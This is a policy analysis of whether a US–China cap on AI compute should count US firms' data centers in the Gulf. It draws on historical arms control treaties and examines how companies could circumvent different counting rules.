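China could quote American analysts to argue that the Gulf should count. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman wrote that the United States must expand "its aggregate compute capacity" through partnerships overseas "to outscale China", and named the Gulf as the main place to do it. In November 2025 the US government had allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Soliman called a modest start compared with the roughly 500,000 chips that one gigawatt would take.

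Soliman's think tank memo does not bind the US government, and he had a reason to stress the deals' value to Washington because he was arguing for them. But American negotiators would find it hard to dismiss the idea as a Chinese invention. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND who worries about the Gulf deals, also expected American companies to be the largest users of chips in the region.

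#### A reason to refuse, or an excuse

China also may not want a cap at all, in which case it could use the Gulf as an excuse. On nuclear weapons, Beijing insists that the countries with the largest arsenals make deep cuts before it joins negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes this demand as a formula China has long used to avoid substantive arms control, and cites the Pentagon's view that Beijing shows "no appetite" for talks.

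Because the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, Beijing could easily apply the same formula and say that the Americans should cut first. Counting Stargate UAE would not meet that demand. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, though, because a compute deal would probably include some relief from export controls, which China is not getting in return for nuclear cuts.

### Why China might accept exclusion, or prefer it

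Chinese companies also rely on compute rented abroad. Estimates of its share of China's AI compute range from about a fifth to two-fifths, with the higher figure coming from ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. A cap that counted compute by territory would leave all of this rented compute out of China's total.

Whether Beijing would like this exemption depends on what it is trying to protect. The table shows how much compute, in millions of H100e, each side's companies could use if both countries filled their allowance. It uses the same hypothetical cap of 5 million H100e as before, and rough late-2026 estimates of offshore compute: 4.5 million for American companies and 1 million for Chinese ones.

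| Terms of the deal | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| User counting for both | 5 | 5 |
| Territorial counting for both, Chinese renting allowed | 9.5 | 6 |
| Territorial counting for both, Chinese renting blocked | 9.5 | 5 |
| Territorial counting for American companies, user counting for Chinese ones | 9.5 | 5 |

If Beijing mainly wants its companies to have more chips, it should prefer territorial counting with renting allowed, which gives them 6 million instead of 5 million. If it mainly wants to close the gap with the United States, it should prefer user counting, because territorial counting leaves Chinese companies 3.5 million chips behind.

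The last two rows have the same totals, so a territorial rule that sounds equal would work like an openly unequal one if the United States kept the November rule in force and enforced it fully. China would therefore consider the export controls and the counting rule together. The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that remote access "has been curtailed", so Chinese negotiators could not assume that their companies would keep the extra million.

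If the cap were much higher, at 20 million H100e, then under user counting Chinese companies could include every chip they rent and still be far below the limit. American companies would have to make all the cuts. Beijing could then demand that offshore compute count without giving up anything for some time. China would lose the most from such a demand if the cap were close to its own total.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover. Under territorial counting, those chips would count against the American allowance, so Beijing would have no reason to object. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official who discussed the rule with ChinaTalk, wants the Commerce Department to close this gap immediately, and a cap would give Washington another reason to do so.

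The Gulf data centers may also be too small at first for China to reject a deal it wanted for other reasons. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE would add less than 1 percent to the US total. The rest of the campus could be large enough to matter, so China would have more reason to ask for a limit on future growth than to insist on counting the first chips.

Relief from export controls could be worth more to China than a favorable counting rule. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. The article describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. In a similar trade, China could agree not to count US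 firms' data centers in places like Abu Dhabi if Washington allowed better chips into Chinese data centers in places like Guizhou.

How much China would give up for American chips is uncertain. Bessent has pointed to weak Chinese orders for the H200, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of them. That would equal more than half of the 3.6 million H100e estimated to be in China at the end of 2026. Companies can cancel orders before delivery, so the two accounts may describe different times.

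### What inclusion would cost Beijing

Counting chips by user would require China to disclose which of its companies rent chips abroad, where, and how many. ByteDance and its competitors would have to reveal contracts that the data center owners now keep confidential. American officials could use this information to find gaps in US export controls.

Some landlords would be at legal risk as well. McGuire says that under the new rule, a data center that gave at least half its computing power to Chinese companies was violating US controls even before the rule came out. If the US government enforces this reading, a treaty declaration listing Chinese tenants in Malaysia could be used as evidence against the company that housed them. China would therefore want a promise that neither side would use declarations for export enforcement. American officials might find that promise hard to give, because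 it would protect companies they suspect of breaking the law.

China's record on disclosure is mixed. In the white paper, it argues that countries should decide for themselves how transparent to be about their nuclear forces, and that openness about intentions matters most at present, whereas counting rented chips requires numbers and addresses. But China has accepted extensive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had made 701 visits there, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites. Beijing will evidently let inspectors into ordinary companies if a treaty imposes the same duty on everyone. Those inspections took place in China, though, whereas many of the records about Chinese cloud customers would be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

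Owner counting would cause a different problem. In September 2025 Washington extended export restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a company on its blacklist. China's Commerce Ministry called the change "extremely malicious", according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). A treaty that traced chips to their owner's ultimate parent company would use much the same method, though it would apply to both countries and serve a different purpose. Inspectors would also have to deal with sales like that of Honor, the smartphone brand that Huawei sold in 2020 to a group of buyers including the Chinese government. American critics suspected such deals could help companies avoid controls.

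Counting Gulf sites could also damage China's relations with the Gulf. If Beijing insisted that G42's chips were American, it would be treating an Emirati company as part of an American bloc, despite its usual opposition to dividing the world into blocs. Axios reported in 2025 that the UAE remained a close economic partner of China and had military ties with it. Goodrich expects the Gulf states to keep hedging between China and the United States.

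The Gulf governments would have practical objections too. American companies might cancel projects there if each one counted against a fixed allowance, and the host states could blame China for the lost investment. China could partly address these objections by asking for user counting, which would leave out chips that Emirati customers rented for their own work.

### Why Washington might refuse to count them

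Compute is one of the few areas where the United States is clearly ahead. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says China leads in open-source models, the use of AI in industry and government, and power generation, while the United States leads in capital and compute. The article argues that the race would be much closer without the US compute advantage. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. From that point of view, a cap that included US firms' chips in Abu Dhabi would reduce the number they could have in Texas.

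American officials could also say that they do not control the Gulf sites. In the Axios article, Goodrich asked how much control you have when the computers are "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". If the US had to count the chips there in full, they would use up part of its cap even though it might not have that capacity in a crisis.

Selling chips abroad is itself a goal of American policy. Soliman argues that clear rules for the Gulf would encourage other emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. If a sale to a Gulf partner reduced how much compute American companies could install at home, those companies would lobby against the sale, and Huawei might win the customer more easily. This objection applies more to counting by owner or export license than to counting by user, because Humain's purchases for Saudi customers would not add to the US total under a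 user rule.

US officials might also worry about how many other data centers would have to count. If compute in the UAE is American because an American company uses it, so is compute that Google uses in Finland or Microsoft uses in Japan. The treaty would then affect data centers in allied countries that never joined it, and those allies could reasonably ask why the US had negotiated about them with China.

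### Why Washington might prefer to count them

American security officials have spent the autumn trying to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips. If China won relief from the November rule, counting chips by who uses them would still keep those rented chips under a limit, but the United States would have to accept the same rule for the chips OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi.

Counting data centers abroad could also help Washington keep its lead at a chosen size. AI Frontiers proposes a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one, with the quality of exported chips pegged to what Chinese manufacturers can make. To know whether the advantage had stayed fixed, officials would need a reliable figure for all the compute Chinese companies used, including chips abroad. Treaty declarations would be a better source for that figure than estimates from customs records and satellite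 images.

People who want data centers built in the United States have another reason to count those in the Gulf. Under territorial counting, a company that had reached the American limit could expand only by building abroad. Goodrich compares the Gulf's subsidies for AI with the foreign subsidies that drew flat-screen, semiconductor and solar manufacturing out of the United States. A cap that exempted the Gulf would add a legal incentive to the financial one. Under user counting, a chip in Abu Dhabi would use up as much of the allowance as a chip in Ohio. Counting by user would suit Trump's wish to keep data centers in the country, and it would not require a tax.

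Officials who distrust the Gulf states might welcome counting these data centers under a treaty, because it would require regular declarations of where the chips were and who used them. Some in Washington fear that China could get American chips through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced a bill to require location checks for advanced AI chips, and the declarations would partly serve the same purpose.

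Congress may care more about the export controls than about the counting rule. The House passed a bill to restrict remote access in January 2026, and the chairman of its China committee, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. GZERO Media expects lawmakers to attach more chip controls to the annual defense bill in December. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where the easiest position to defend would be to keep the controls on Chinese renting and leave American data centers abroad uncounted, but that is also the position China has the most reason to reject.

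### What would show which account is right

The most direct test would be to offer Chinese experts two deals at an unofficial meeting. In one, both countries would count the chips their companies use anywhere. In the other, neither would count chips abroad, and Chinese companies could keep renting them. If the experts chose the first, that would suggest they care more about limiting the gap with the United States than about gaining extra capacity. If they rejected both, data centers in the Gulf are probably not the main obstacle to a deal. Experts at such meetings don't commit their government, but they often know what it would consider.

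Beijing's requests in the trade talks would be better evidence, because it would have to give something up in return. The 90-day window for data centers with existing Chinese customers ends in February 2027. If China offers minerals or tariff cuts to get the November rule withdrawn, offshore renting must matter to it, and it should find territorial counting more attractive. If it lets the deadline pass and pushes its companies toward domestic chips, it has less to lose from user counting. Investors seem to expect some shift toward domestic chips. Shares in the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC rose as much as 9 percent the day after the announcement, according to The Business Times, while shares in two AI developers fell.

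Stargate UAE is expected to open in December, and China's response will also help show whether it wants such data centers counted. An official complaint that the United States was moving its computing power abroad to gain an advantage would suggest that it does. Silence would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because China has commercial reasons to avoid criticizing the UAE in public.

The wording of any Chinese proposal in the new AI dialogue would determine whether it covered US firms' data centers in the Gulf. A cap on computing power "within each country's territory" would exclude them, while a cap on computing power that each country's companies "own, control or use" would include them, along with the capacity Chinese companies rent in Johor.

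## How did earlier treaties count weapons kept abroad?

For most of the 1970s, Washington and Moscow argued over whether American nuclear aircraft in Europe should count toward the US total. The treaty they finally signed left the aircraft out, and both sides promised not to get around its limits through other countries. That treaty is the closest precedent for leaving US firms' chips in the Gulf out of a compute cap. Other treaties counted weapons abroad under two ceilings at once, pooled them with an ally's weapons, or banned them.

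### American aircraft in Europe and the SALT talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and dealt with long-range nuclear weapons. The United States also had shorter-range aircraft at bases and on carriers in and around Europe, which negotiators called forward-based systems. The Soviet Union wanted them counted because some could drop nuclear bombs on Soviet cities, just as a bomber from North Dakota could. The United States answered that the aircraft were there to defend its allies, and that the Soviet Union had its own medium-range weapons aimed at Western Europe.

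The first agreement, in 1972, postponed the question. It froze missile launchers, did not cover aircraft, and left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The American *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics would call this Soviet superiority and say that the United States had nothing left to bargain with in the next round except its forward-based systems and its allies' forces.

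In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Neither American aircraft in Europe nor British and French nuclear forces would count toward this limit. According to a US record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet side said it had raised forward-based systems with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger but had "finally agreed to leave that issue aside".

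The Soviet summary of the deal used the term "heavy bombers", where the Soviets had previously said "strategic bombers". In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal took this change as proof that they had dropped their demand. He also saw that it would help the United States keep its FB-111, a medium bomber with a strategic role, out of the count. One adjective could therefore decide whether a class of aircraft counted, much as the choice of "own" or "use" in a compute cap could decide whether Stargate UAE counts.

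#### What Moscow received

The Vladivostok deal limited the number of launchers but not throw weight, the payload a missile can deliver, and it let the Soviet Union keep its heavy missiles. US Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had wanted the talks to correct the American disadvantage in throw weight, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. The Soviet Union had tested its heavy RS-20 missile with ten warheads, while the United States had deployed its Minuteman III with no more than three.

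Historians commonly describe this as trading the aircraft for the heavy missiles, although neither side wrote that into the agreement. A deal that gave China better chips and left the Gulf data centers uncounted would be a similar trade.

The Soviet Union also wanted to leave out a bomber that NATO called Backfire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, whether to count Backfire and how to treat cruise missiles were the two biggest disputes of the following years. Backfire stayed out of the total, but in June 1979 Brezhnev confirmed in writing that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. President Jimmy Carter replied that the United States was signing on the basis of that commitment.

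At that rate the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, equal to almost 9 percent of the final limit on counted weapons. The pledge slowed the growth of the uncounted Backfire force but didn't cap its size. A US pledge to send no more than a fixed number of chips to the Gulf each year would work the same way. The 500,000 chips a year in the reported draft deal with the UAE could serve as a starting point, although that figure was an allowance for a partner, and China would want a smaller one.

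#### The promise in Article XII

SALT II set the total at 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Article II named the bombers that counted, which on the American side were the B-52 and the B-1. Article III set the totals without any geographic limit, so a B-52 counted whether it was in Louisiana or on Guam. The planes in Europe were left out because nuclear-capable fighters didn't count anywhere. A compute treaty couldn't easily exclude chips abroad by type, because the chips in Abu Dhabi are the same models as those in Texas.

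In Article XII, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". This is the model for what arms control lawyers call a non-circumvention clause. The documents attached to the treaty don't explain what counts as circumvention, though they explain many other terms in detail. For instance, they define a "significant increase" in test launchers as 15 percent or more.

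During the SALT II talks, European allies feared that the Soviet Union could use the clause to object when the United States shared cruise missile technology with them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*. The Carter administration told its NATO allies that the clause only spelled out a duty that comes with any treaty. On this reading, the United States could continue its existing cooperation with them and help modernize their forces.

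The drafting history is consistent with the American reading. A joint draft from November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had one article on circumvention and another on transferring weapons to other countries. A US paper of the time proposed deleting both and returning to the subject later. The final treaty includes only the circumvention article, so the Soviet Union obtained a general promise but no specific ban on transfers.

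If a compute cap used the same sentence, both governments could again sign it and disagree about its meaning. The United States could say that OpenAI's use of chips in Abu Dhabi was existing cooperation with a partner, while China could say that moving new capacity there after signing was circumvention through another state. Negotiators could avoid much of this disagreement by listing existing sites and their capacity, and agreeing that growth beyond the list would count toward the cap.

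#### How SALT II fared

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Carter still announced later that year that the United States would comply, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and both governments largely respected the limits for several years.

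At Vienna the two leaders agreed that either side could raise any subject in the next round of talks, and NZPA-Reuter's *Some misgivings in Europe* reported in 1979 that this round was expected to cover nuclear arms positioned in Europe. Separate talks instead led to a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and sent inspectors to bases in third countries, but didn't cover the aircraft. Excluding the aircraft had made a deal possible in the 1970s, but Moscow still saw them as a threat.

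### Tanks in Germany

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, counted some of the aircraft that SALT II had left out. It covered tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its list of combat aircraft included the American F-4 and F-111.

The 1990 treaty set its main limits for two groups of states, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. An American tank in Germany counted toward NATO's total just as a German one did, so which member owned it made little difference to the balance between the blocs. Each group divided its allowance among its members, and extra limits for geographic zones kept either side from massing its weapons near the dividing line.

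The Warsaw Pact, one of the blocs, dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force in November 1992. Former Soviet allies soon wanted to join NATO, which would have put them on the other side of the balance they had helped negotiate. Russia also worried that NATO would station forces in the new member states. In November 1999 the treaty's members signed an adapted version that replaced the group limits with limits on individual countries. Each country would have a national ceiling, and those with territory in the treaty area would also have a territorial ceiling (The White House, 1999).

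#### One tank, two ceilings

The adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe has national ceilings (Article IV), which limit the weapons a country has anywhere in the treaty area, and territorial ceilings (Article V), which limit all the weapons on a country's soil, including other countries' weapons. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001), a Dutch official publication, prints the adapted text in English. The United States could have 1,812 tanks in the treaty area. Germany could have 3,444 of its own, and up to 4,704 tanks could be in Germany, including foreign ones.

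The table shows how one tank would have counted.

| Where the tank is and who has it | US national ceiling (1,812) | German national ceiling (3,444) | German territorial ceiling (4,704) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tank in Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same tank after the US moves it to Poland | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same tank after the US sells it to Germany | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same tank after the US ships it to Texas | 0 | 0 | 0 |

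Counting the American tank twice caused no error, because nobody added the national and territorial figures together. The national ceiling limited each army's strength, and the territorial ceiling limited how many weapons could be concentrated in one place. If Germany had filled its own allowance, the territorial ceiling would have left room for 1,260 foreign tanks, so the United States couldn't have brought in all 1,812 of its tanks unless Germany gave up some of its own.

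The ceilings also determined which countries could host foreign forces. Luxembourg had a national ceiling of zero tanks and a territorial ceiling of 143, so it could host allies' tanks but have none of its own. Poland's two ceilings were both 1,730, so it could permanently host an American tank only if it kept fewer of its own than the treaty allowed.

A compute treaty could set an American ceiling that covered US firms' chips everywhere and a separate ceiling for all the AI chips in the UAE. Suppose, using invented figures, that the American ceiling were 20 million H100e and the Emirati one 2 million. If OpenAI used all of Stargate UAE once it was completed, the site's expected 2,021,000 H100e would take up about a tenth of the American ceiling and slightly exceed the Emirati one. The UAE would have to join the treaty for this to work, and it would want a ceiling high enough for its own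 needs.

#### What the small print covered

The adapted treaty had several provisions that a compute cap could borrow.

- Article IV said that every weapon of the limited kinds in the area had to count toward some member's national ceiling, apart from specific exceptions. A US–China cap could not have such a rule if the host states stayed out, because a chip owned and used by an Emirati company would have no ceiling to count toward.
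- Article VII let countries exceed a territorial ceiling temporarily. Germany could normally host up to 153 extra tanks, or 459 in exceptional circumstances. If an exercise kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days, it became a "temporary deployment" with stricter reporting. A similar rule could deal with companies that rent a very large cluster for a month.
- Article XII exempted infantry fighting vehicles that belonged to internal security forces, but only up to a threshold. Any above the threshold counted, so a government could not hide an army inside its police. A cap could exempt small offshore sites in the same way.
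- Article XIX gave each member the right to withdraw if another built up weapons outside the treaty's limits to the point of obviously threatening the balance. If a compute cap left out the Gulf, China could ask for the same right in case the sites there grew too large.

The treaties differed over weapons that were not in service. SALT II counted weapons in storage, under repair or in the last stage of construction. The CFE treaty exempted those still in manufacture or awaiting export. A compute cap that followed SALT II would count chips in a warehouse, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, while one that followed the CFE treaty might not count them until they reached a buyer.

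Combat aircraft and helicopters had national ceilings but no territorial ones, presumably because they can fly to another country within hours. Computing work can move even faster, so a company that reached the limit in the UAE could send its jobs to chips in Finland the same day. A territorial ceiling would therefore restrain the company's total computing less than such ceilings restrained an army's tanks.

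#### Why the adapted treaty never took effect

Article XXII of the adapted treaty required all 30 members to ratify it. NATO governments refused to do so until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the members signed the treaty in Istanbul. Russia denied that those promises had anything to do with ratification. The dispute concerned one of the treaty's principles, since Article I allowed foreign weapons on a member's territory only with that member's explicit consent or on another basis in international law, such as a Security Council resolution.

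The Dutch Treaty Database records that Russia ratified with conditions, some of which concerned other members' promises on territorial ceilings. Russia suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty in 2007. According to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, Russia formally withdrew in 2023 and NATO members suspended their participation that December.

Something other than the double ceilings stopped the treaty, but the ceilings were also easier to agree on than they look, because the American limit was well above what the United States had in the area. According to the Arms Control Association, the limit for all five kinds of weapon fell from 13,088 to 7,582, while the United States had 3,465 there at the start of 1999. A compute cap that forced American companies to switch off chips would be much harder to agree on than a weapons limit more than twice what the United States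 had.

### Dominion warships and the British Empire

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 treated the British Empire as a single party, with a long-term limit of 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States had the same limit, and Japan had 315,000 tons (full text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Australia, Canada and New Zealand were self-governing dominions within the Empire, but the treaty didn't give them separate totals. Australia sank its own battlecruiser off Sydney in 1924 because the ship counted toward the total that Britain had agreed to reduce.

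Counting dominion ships in the British total stopped London from getting around its limit by placing battleships in the Australian navy and still relying on them in a war. Delegates from all three dominions signed the treaty as part of the Empire's delegation, so they had agreed to share one limit. Their governments had close ties to London and expected to fight on the same side.

A compute cap might set one total for the United States and the UAE, or for the United States and every country that received American chips on favorable terms. But the UAE has not agreed to share a limit with the United States, and it has good relations with China. The bloc might also break up while the treaty is still in force. The 1990 CFE treaty set a combined limit for the Warsaw Pact countries, and the pact dissolved the next year.

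#### The ban on transferring ships

Article XVIII barred the parties from giving, selling or otherwise transferring a warship so that it could join a foreign navy, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Without this ban, a country that had to scrap a battleship could have sold it to a friendly country instead. Britain could presumably still transfer a warship to Australia, since both navies belonged to the same party.

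Shipyards could still build new warships for foreign customers, within limits. Article XVII barred a country at war from taking over a ship it was building for someone else. Without this rule, a country could have used ships ordered for export as a reserve fleet.

A compute treaty could distinguish between old and new chips in much the same way. It could bar Microsoft from selling G42 any chips already counted under the American cap, while letting Nvidia sell newly made ones to Humain. A version of Article XVII would bar the US government from taking over Emirati-owned chips in an emergency. China might doubt that promise, because an American company could already be using those chips.

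The parties exchanged ratifications in August 1923, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The transfer ban outlasted the total limits on battleships because the 1936 naval treaty that followed repeated the ban in Article 22.

### New START's ban on basing abroad

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, avoided the question of how to count weapons based abroad by banning such basing. Under Article IV, paragraph 11, the strategic arms covered by the treaty "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party". The treaty does allow submarines to visit foreign ports, and it lets heavy bombers stay abroad temporarily if the other side receives notice (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, "The World and Japan" Database).

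If all of a country's weapons stay at home, counting them by owner and counting them by territory give the same total. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses, required this for the systems it covered. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying them outside their own territory or transferring them to other states.

By 2010, New START's ban on basing strategic arms abroad required neither side to give up much. Russia had brought home the Soviet weapons left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the 1990s. The American bombs in Europe were outside the treaty because the aircraft based there to carry them were not strategic. China still demands that the United States bring those bombs home. The treaty ran for its full term, including a five-year extension, and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but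 said it would keep to the numerical limits.

A ban on keeping compute abroad would be far more disruptive than one on weapons. Amazon would have to shut down its AI capacity in the UAE and Bahrain, and Google would have to take its AI chips out of Finland. Because G42 probably owns the hardware at Stargate UAE, the treaty would also need to forbid selling chips to G42 or using foreign-owned chips.

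Article XIII of New START banned transfers to third countries but exempted cooperation that already existed when the treaty was signed. The exemption protected Britain's arrangement to draw Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. American negotiators could ask for a similar exemption for Stargate UAE, particularly once its first buildings are running.

### The solutions side by side

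| Solution | Treaty | How a weapon abroad counted | How the treaty fared | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, with a promise | SALT II, 1979 | Aircraft of unlisted types did not count | Never ratified, but largely observed for several years | Offshore chips don't count, and both sides promise not to use them to defeat the cap |
| Count it twice | Adapted CFE treaty, 1999 | Toward the owner's national ceiling and, for tanks, other armored vehicles and artillery, the host's territorial one | Never entered into force | A chip in Abu Dhabi counts toward a US ceiling and a UAE ceiling |
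| Count the bloc together | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922; CFE treaty, 1990 | Toward the shared total | The first lapsed in 1936; the Warsaw Pact dissolved before the second took effect | The US and its partners share one ceiling |
| Forbid basing abroad | New START, 2010 | No permanent basing abroad | Expired in 2026 after its full term | US firms keep all their AI chips at home |

SALT II is the easiest of these to copy because the host states would not have to do anything. It suits a first deal while Gulf capacity is still small. The adapted CFE treaty fits the later stages of the Abu Dhabi campus better because copying it would put a limit on the site as well as the companies using it.

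### How data centers differ from weapons

The governments that signed these treaties owned the weapons, so they could order their armies to declare tanks and cut them up. American data centers belong to private companies, and the US government would need domestic law to make Oracle or OpenAI report their chips abroad and stop using some of them. If an Emirati company owned the chips, US law might apply only to the American customer.

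Unlike weapons, data centers abroad also earn money by serving customers, so a company that withdrew chips from the UAE would lose revenue and perhaps its customers. This makes a basing ban much less attractive for chips than for missiles. It is also harder to tell circumvention from ordinary business, because American companies have commercial reasons to build abroad.

A compute cap might have to divide a shared data center between countries. None of these treaties had to divide a tank that way, because a tank normally belonged to one army. Negotiators could still borrow an approach from New START, which counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry, because both sides preferred a simple rule to an exact one. They could agree, for example, that half of a shared site counts as American, and review the fraction every year.

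Location also mattered more for weapons than it does for chips. Moscow wanted the short-range aircraft counted because they were close enough to reach Soviet territory. Moving a chip to Abu Dhabi doesn't make it more capable, so that argument doesn't apply to chips. China's better argument would be that a chip in Abu Dhabi is as useful to OpenAI as the same chip in Texas, where it would count.

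## How could each side get around the cap?

Companies could get around any counting rule, often legally. If chips count by location, American companies could build abroad. If they count by owner, companies could sell the chips to a foreign fund and rent them back without moving them. Counting by user is the hardest rule to avoid, because a company would have to hide that it was the customer or have someone else train its model.

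No compute cap exists yet, so nobody has tried any of this against one. The best evidence comes from the Gulf deals and from how Chinese companies have responded to US export controls.

### Building abroad

Suppose a territorial cap forces an American company to switch off a data center in Texas. The company could move the chips to Abu Dhabi, and its engineers in California could keep using them remotely. The US total would fall, but the company would have as much compute as before.

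The leakage rate measures how much of a cut a country's companies recover this way:

leakage rate = compute they add abroad because of the cap ÷ compute they cut at home

At 0 percent the cap works fully. At 100 percent it only changes where the chips are.

A company could move 1 GW of data center capacity from Texas to Abu Dhabi. The campus there could hold about 500,000 Nvidia B200 chips per gigawatt, based on Lennart Heim's estimate in ChinaTalk. According to National Law Review, a B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 and an H100 about 15,832. One gigawatt of B200s therefore equals about 1,137,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e (500,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832). The table shows several possible outcomes, assuming the Texas site held the same amount.

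| What happens in Abu Dhabi | H100e added for US companies | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips move, and US companies use them all | 1,137,000 | 100% |
| G42 keeps a fifth for its own customers | 910,000 | 80% |
| Half the capacity would have opened there anyway | 569,000 | 50% |
| Only 200 MW of power is ready | 227,000 | 20% |
| Newer chips fill the gigawatt instead | 2,021,000 | 178% |

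G42's share comes from the reported draft deal on chip imports. The last row uses Epoch AI's forecast for the completed Stargate UAE. Leakage can exceed 100 percent because newer chips do more computing with the same power. The company could install them in Abu Dhabi without using up its allowance, but not in Texas.

The leakage rate covers only compute that companies add because of the cap. G42 and its partners began building Stargate UAE before any cap existed, so most of that site wouldn't count as leakage, even though a territorial cap wouldn't cover it. The rate also doesn't work for a cap that freezes both countries at their current level, because neither country cuts its compute. Under a freeze, it is better to compare the compute added abroad with the growth companies give up at home.

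For a large cut, leakage depends mostly on data center capacity abroad. A cap of 20 million H100e would require the United States to remove about 17 million of its estimated 37 million. Rebuilding that compute abroad with B200s would take about 15 GW, three times the capacity of the finished Abu Dhabi campus. That campus could absorb a third of the cut if companies filled it with B200s, or about 60 percent with the newer chips. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE could absorb about 1.5 percent of it.

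China has less reason than the US to move chips abroad to escape a territorial cap. It has an estimated 3.6 million H100e at home, far below a cap of 20 million, and its companies rent chips abroad mainly because export controls keep the best ones out of China. As ChinaTalk points out, China can't make enough AI chips for itself, so any it sent to the Gulf would add to the shortage at home.

#### What would slow a move

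Electricity would be the main obstacle to moving abroad. American companies now look abroad partly because power is scarce at home, but a company that had to close a data center in Texas would be giving up an existing grid connection for a place where only 200 MW may be ready this year. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the United States is among the fastest countries at getting power to new sites. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that the Senate approved a bill on 19 November to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. More power at home would normally keep companies from leaving, but under a territorial cap it would make little difference because they still couldn't add chips in the United States.

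Chip supply would probably not limit leakage much. Critics of the Gulf deals argue in ChinaTalk that big American companies would buy every advanced chip Nvidia could make, so each chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer for the United States. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, disagree and expect the deals to give American companies more compute. This dispute would matter less under a territorial cap, because chips that companies could no longer install in the United States would be available for the Gulf.

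Security risks could deter some companies from building abroad. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers, owners could build underground or install air defenses, but Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Patel and colleagues also point out that an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit into a few terabytes and are comparatively easy to steal.

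A company could avoid some of this risk by keeping its most secret training in Texas and using data centers in Abu Dhabi to answer questions from customers in Asia and Africa. This would leave more of its American allowance for training, and those customers would get faster answers.

Washington could also make moving abroad expensive by enacting Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers. But China could hardly rely on that, since a later president or Congress could repeal the tax.

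#### Closing the gap

A treaty could require that chips moved abroad keep counting, for a fixed period such as three years, toward the cap of the country they left. This would stop a company from shipping existing chips to Abu Dhabi to get under the cap. But it would also affect companies that sell used chips abroad for ordinary reasons, and it wouldn't cover new chips that go straight from the factory to the Gulf. To cover those, the treaty would have to count offshore chips by owner, operator or user, and each of these methods has a weakness.

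### Selling the chips and renting them back

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells something it owns and immediately rents it back from the buyer. As a hypothetical example, Oracle could sell 100,000 H100e of compute to G42 and lease it back for five years. Under owner counting, the US total would fall by 100,000 H100e that day, and Oracle's customers would notice no difference. Published accounts of the Gulf deals don't describe such a sale.

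The chips wouldn't have to leave the United States. In 2025 Core42, G42's cloud business, was running a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth, Texas, according to Patel and colleagues. A treaty that counted chips only by owner would leave out any that Core42 owned there, whoever used them.

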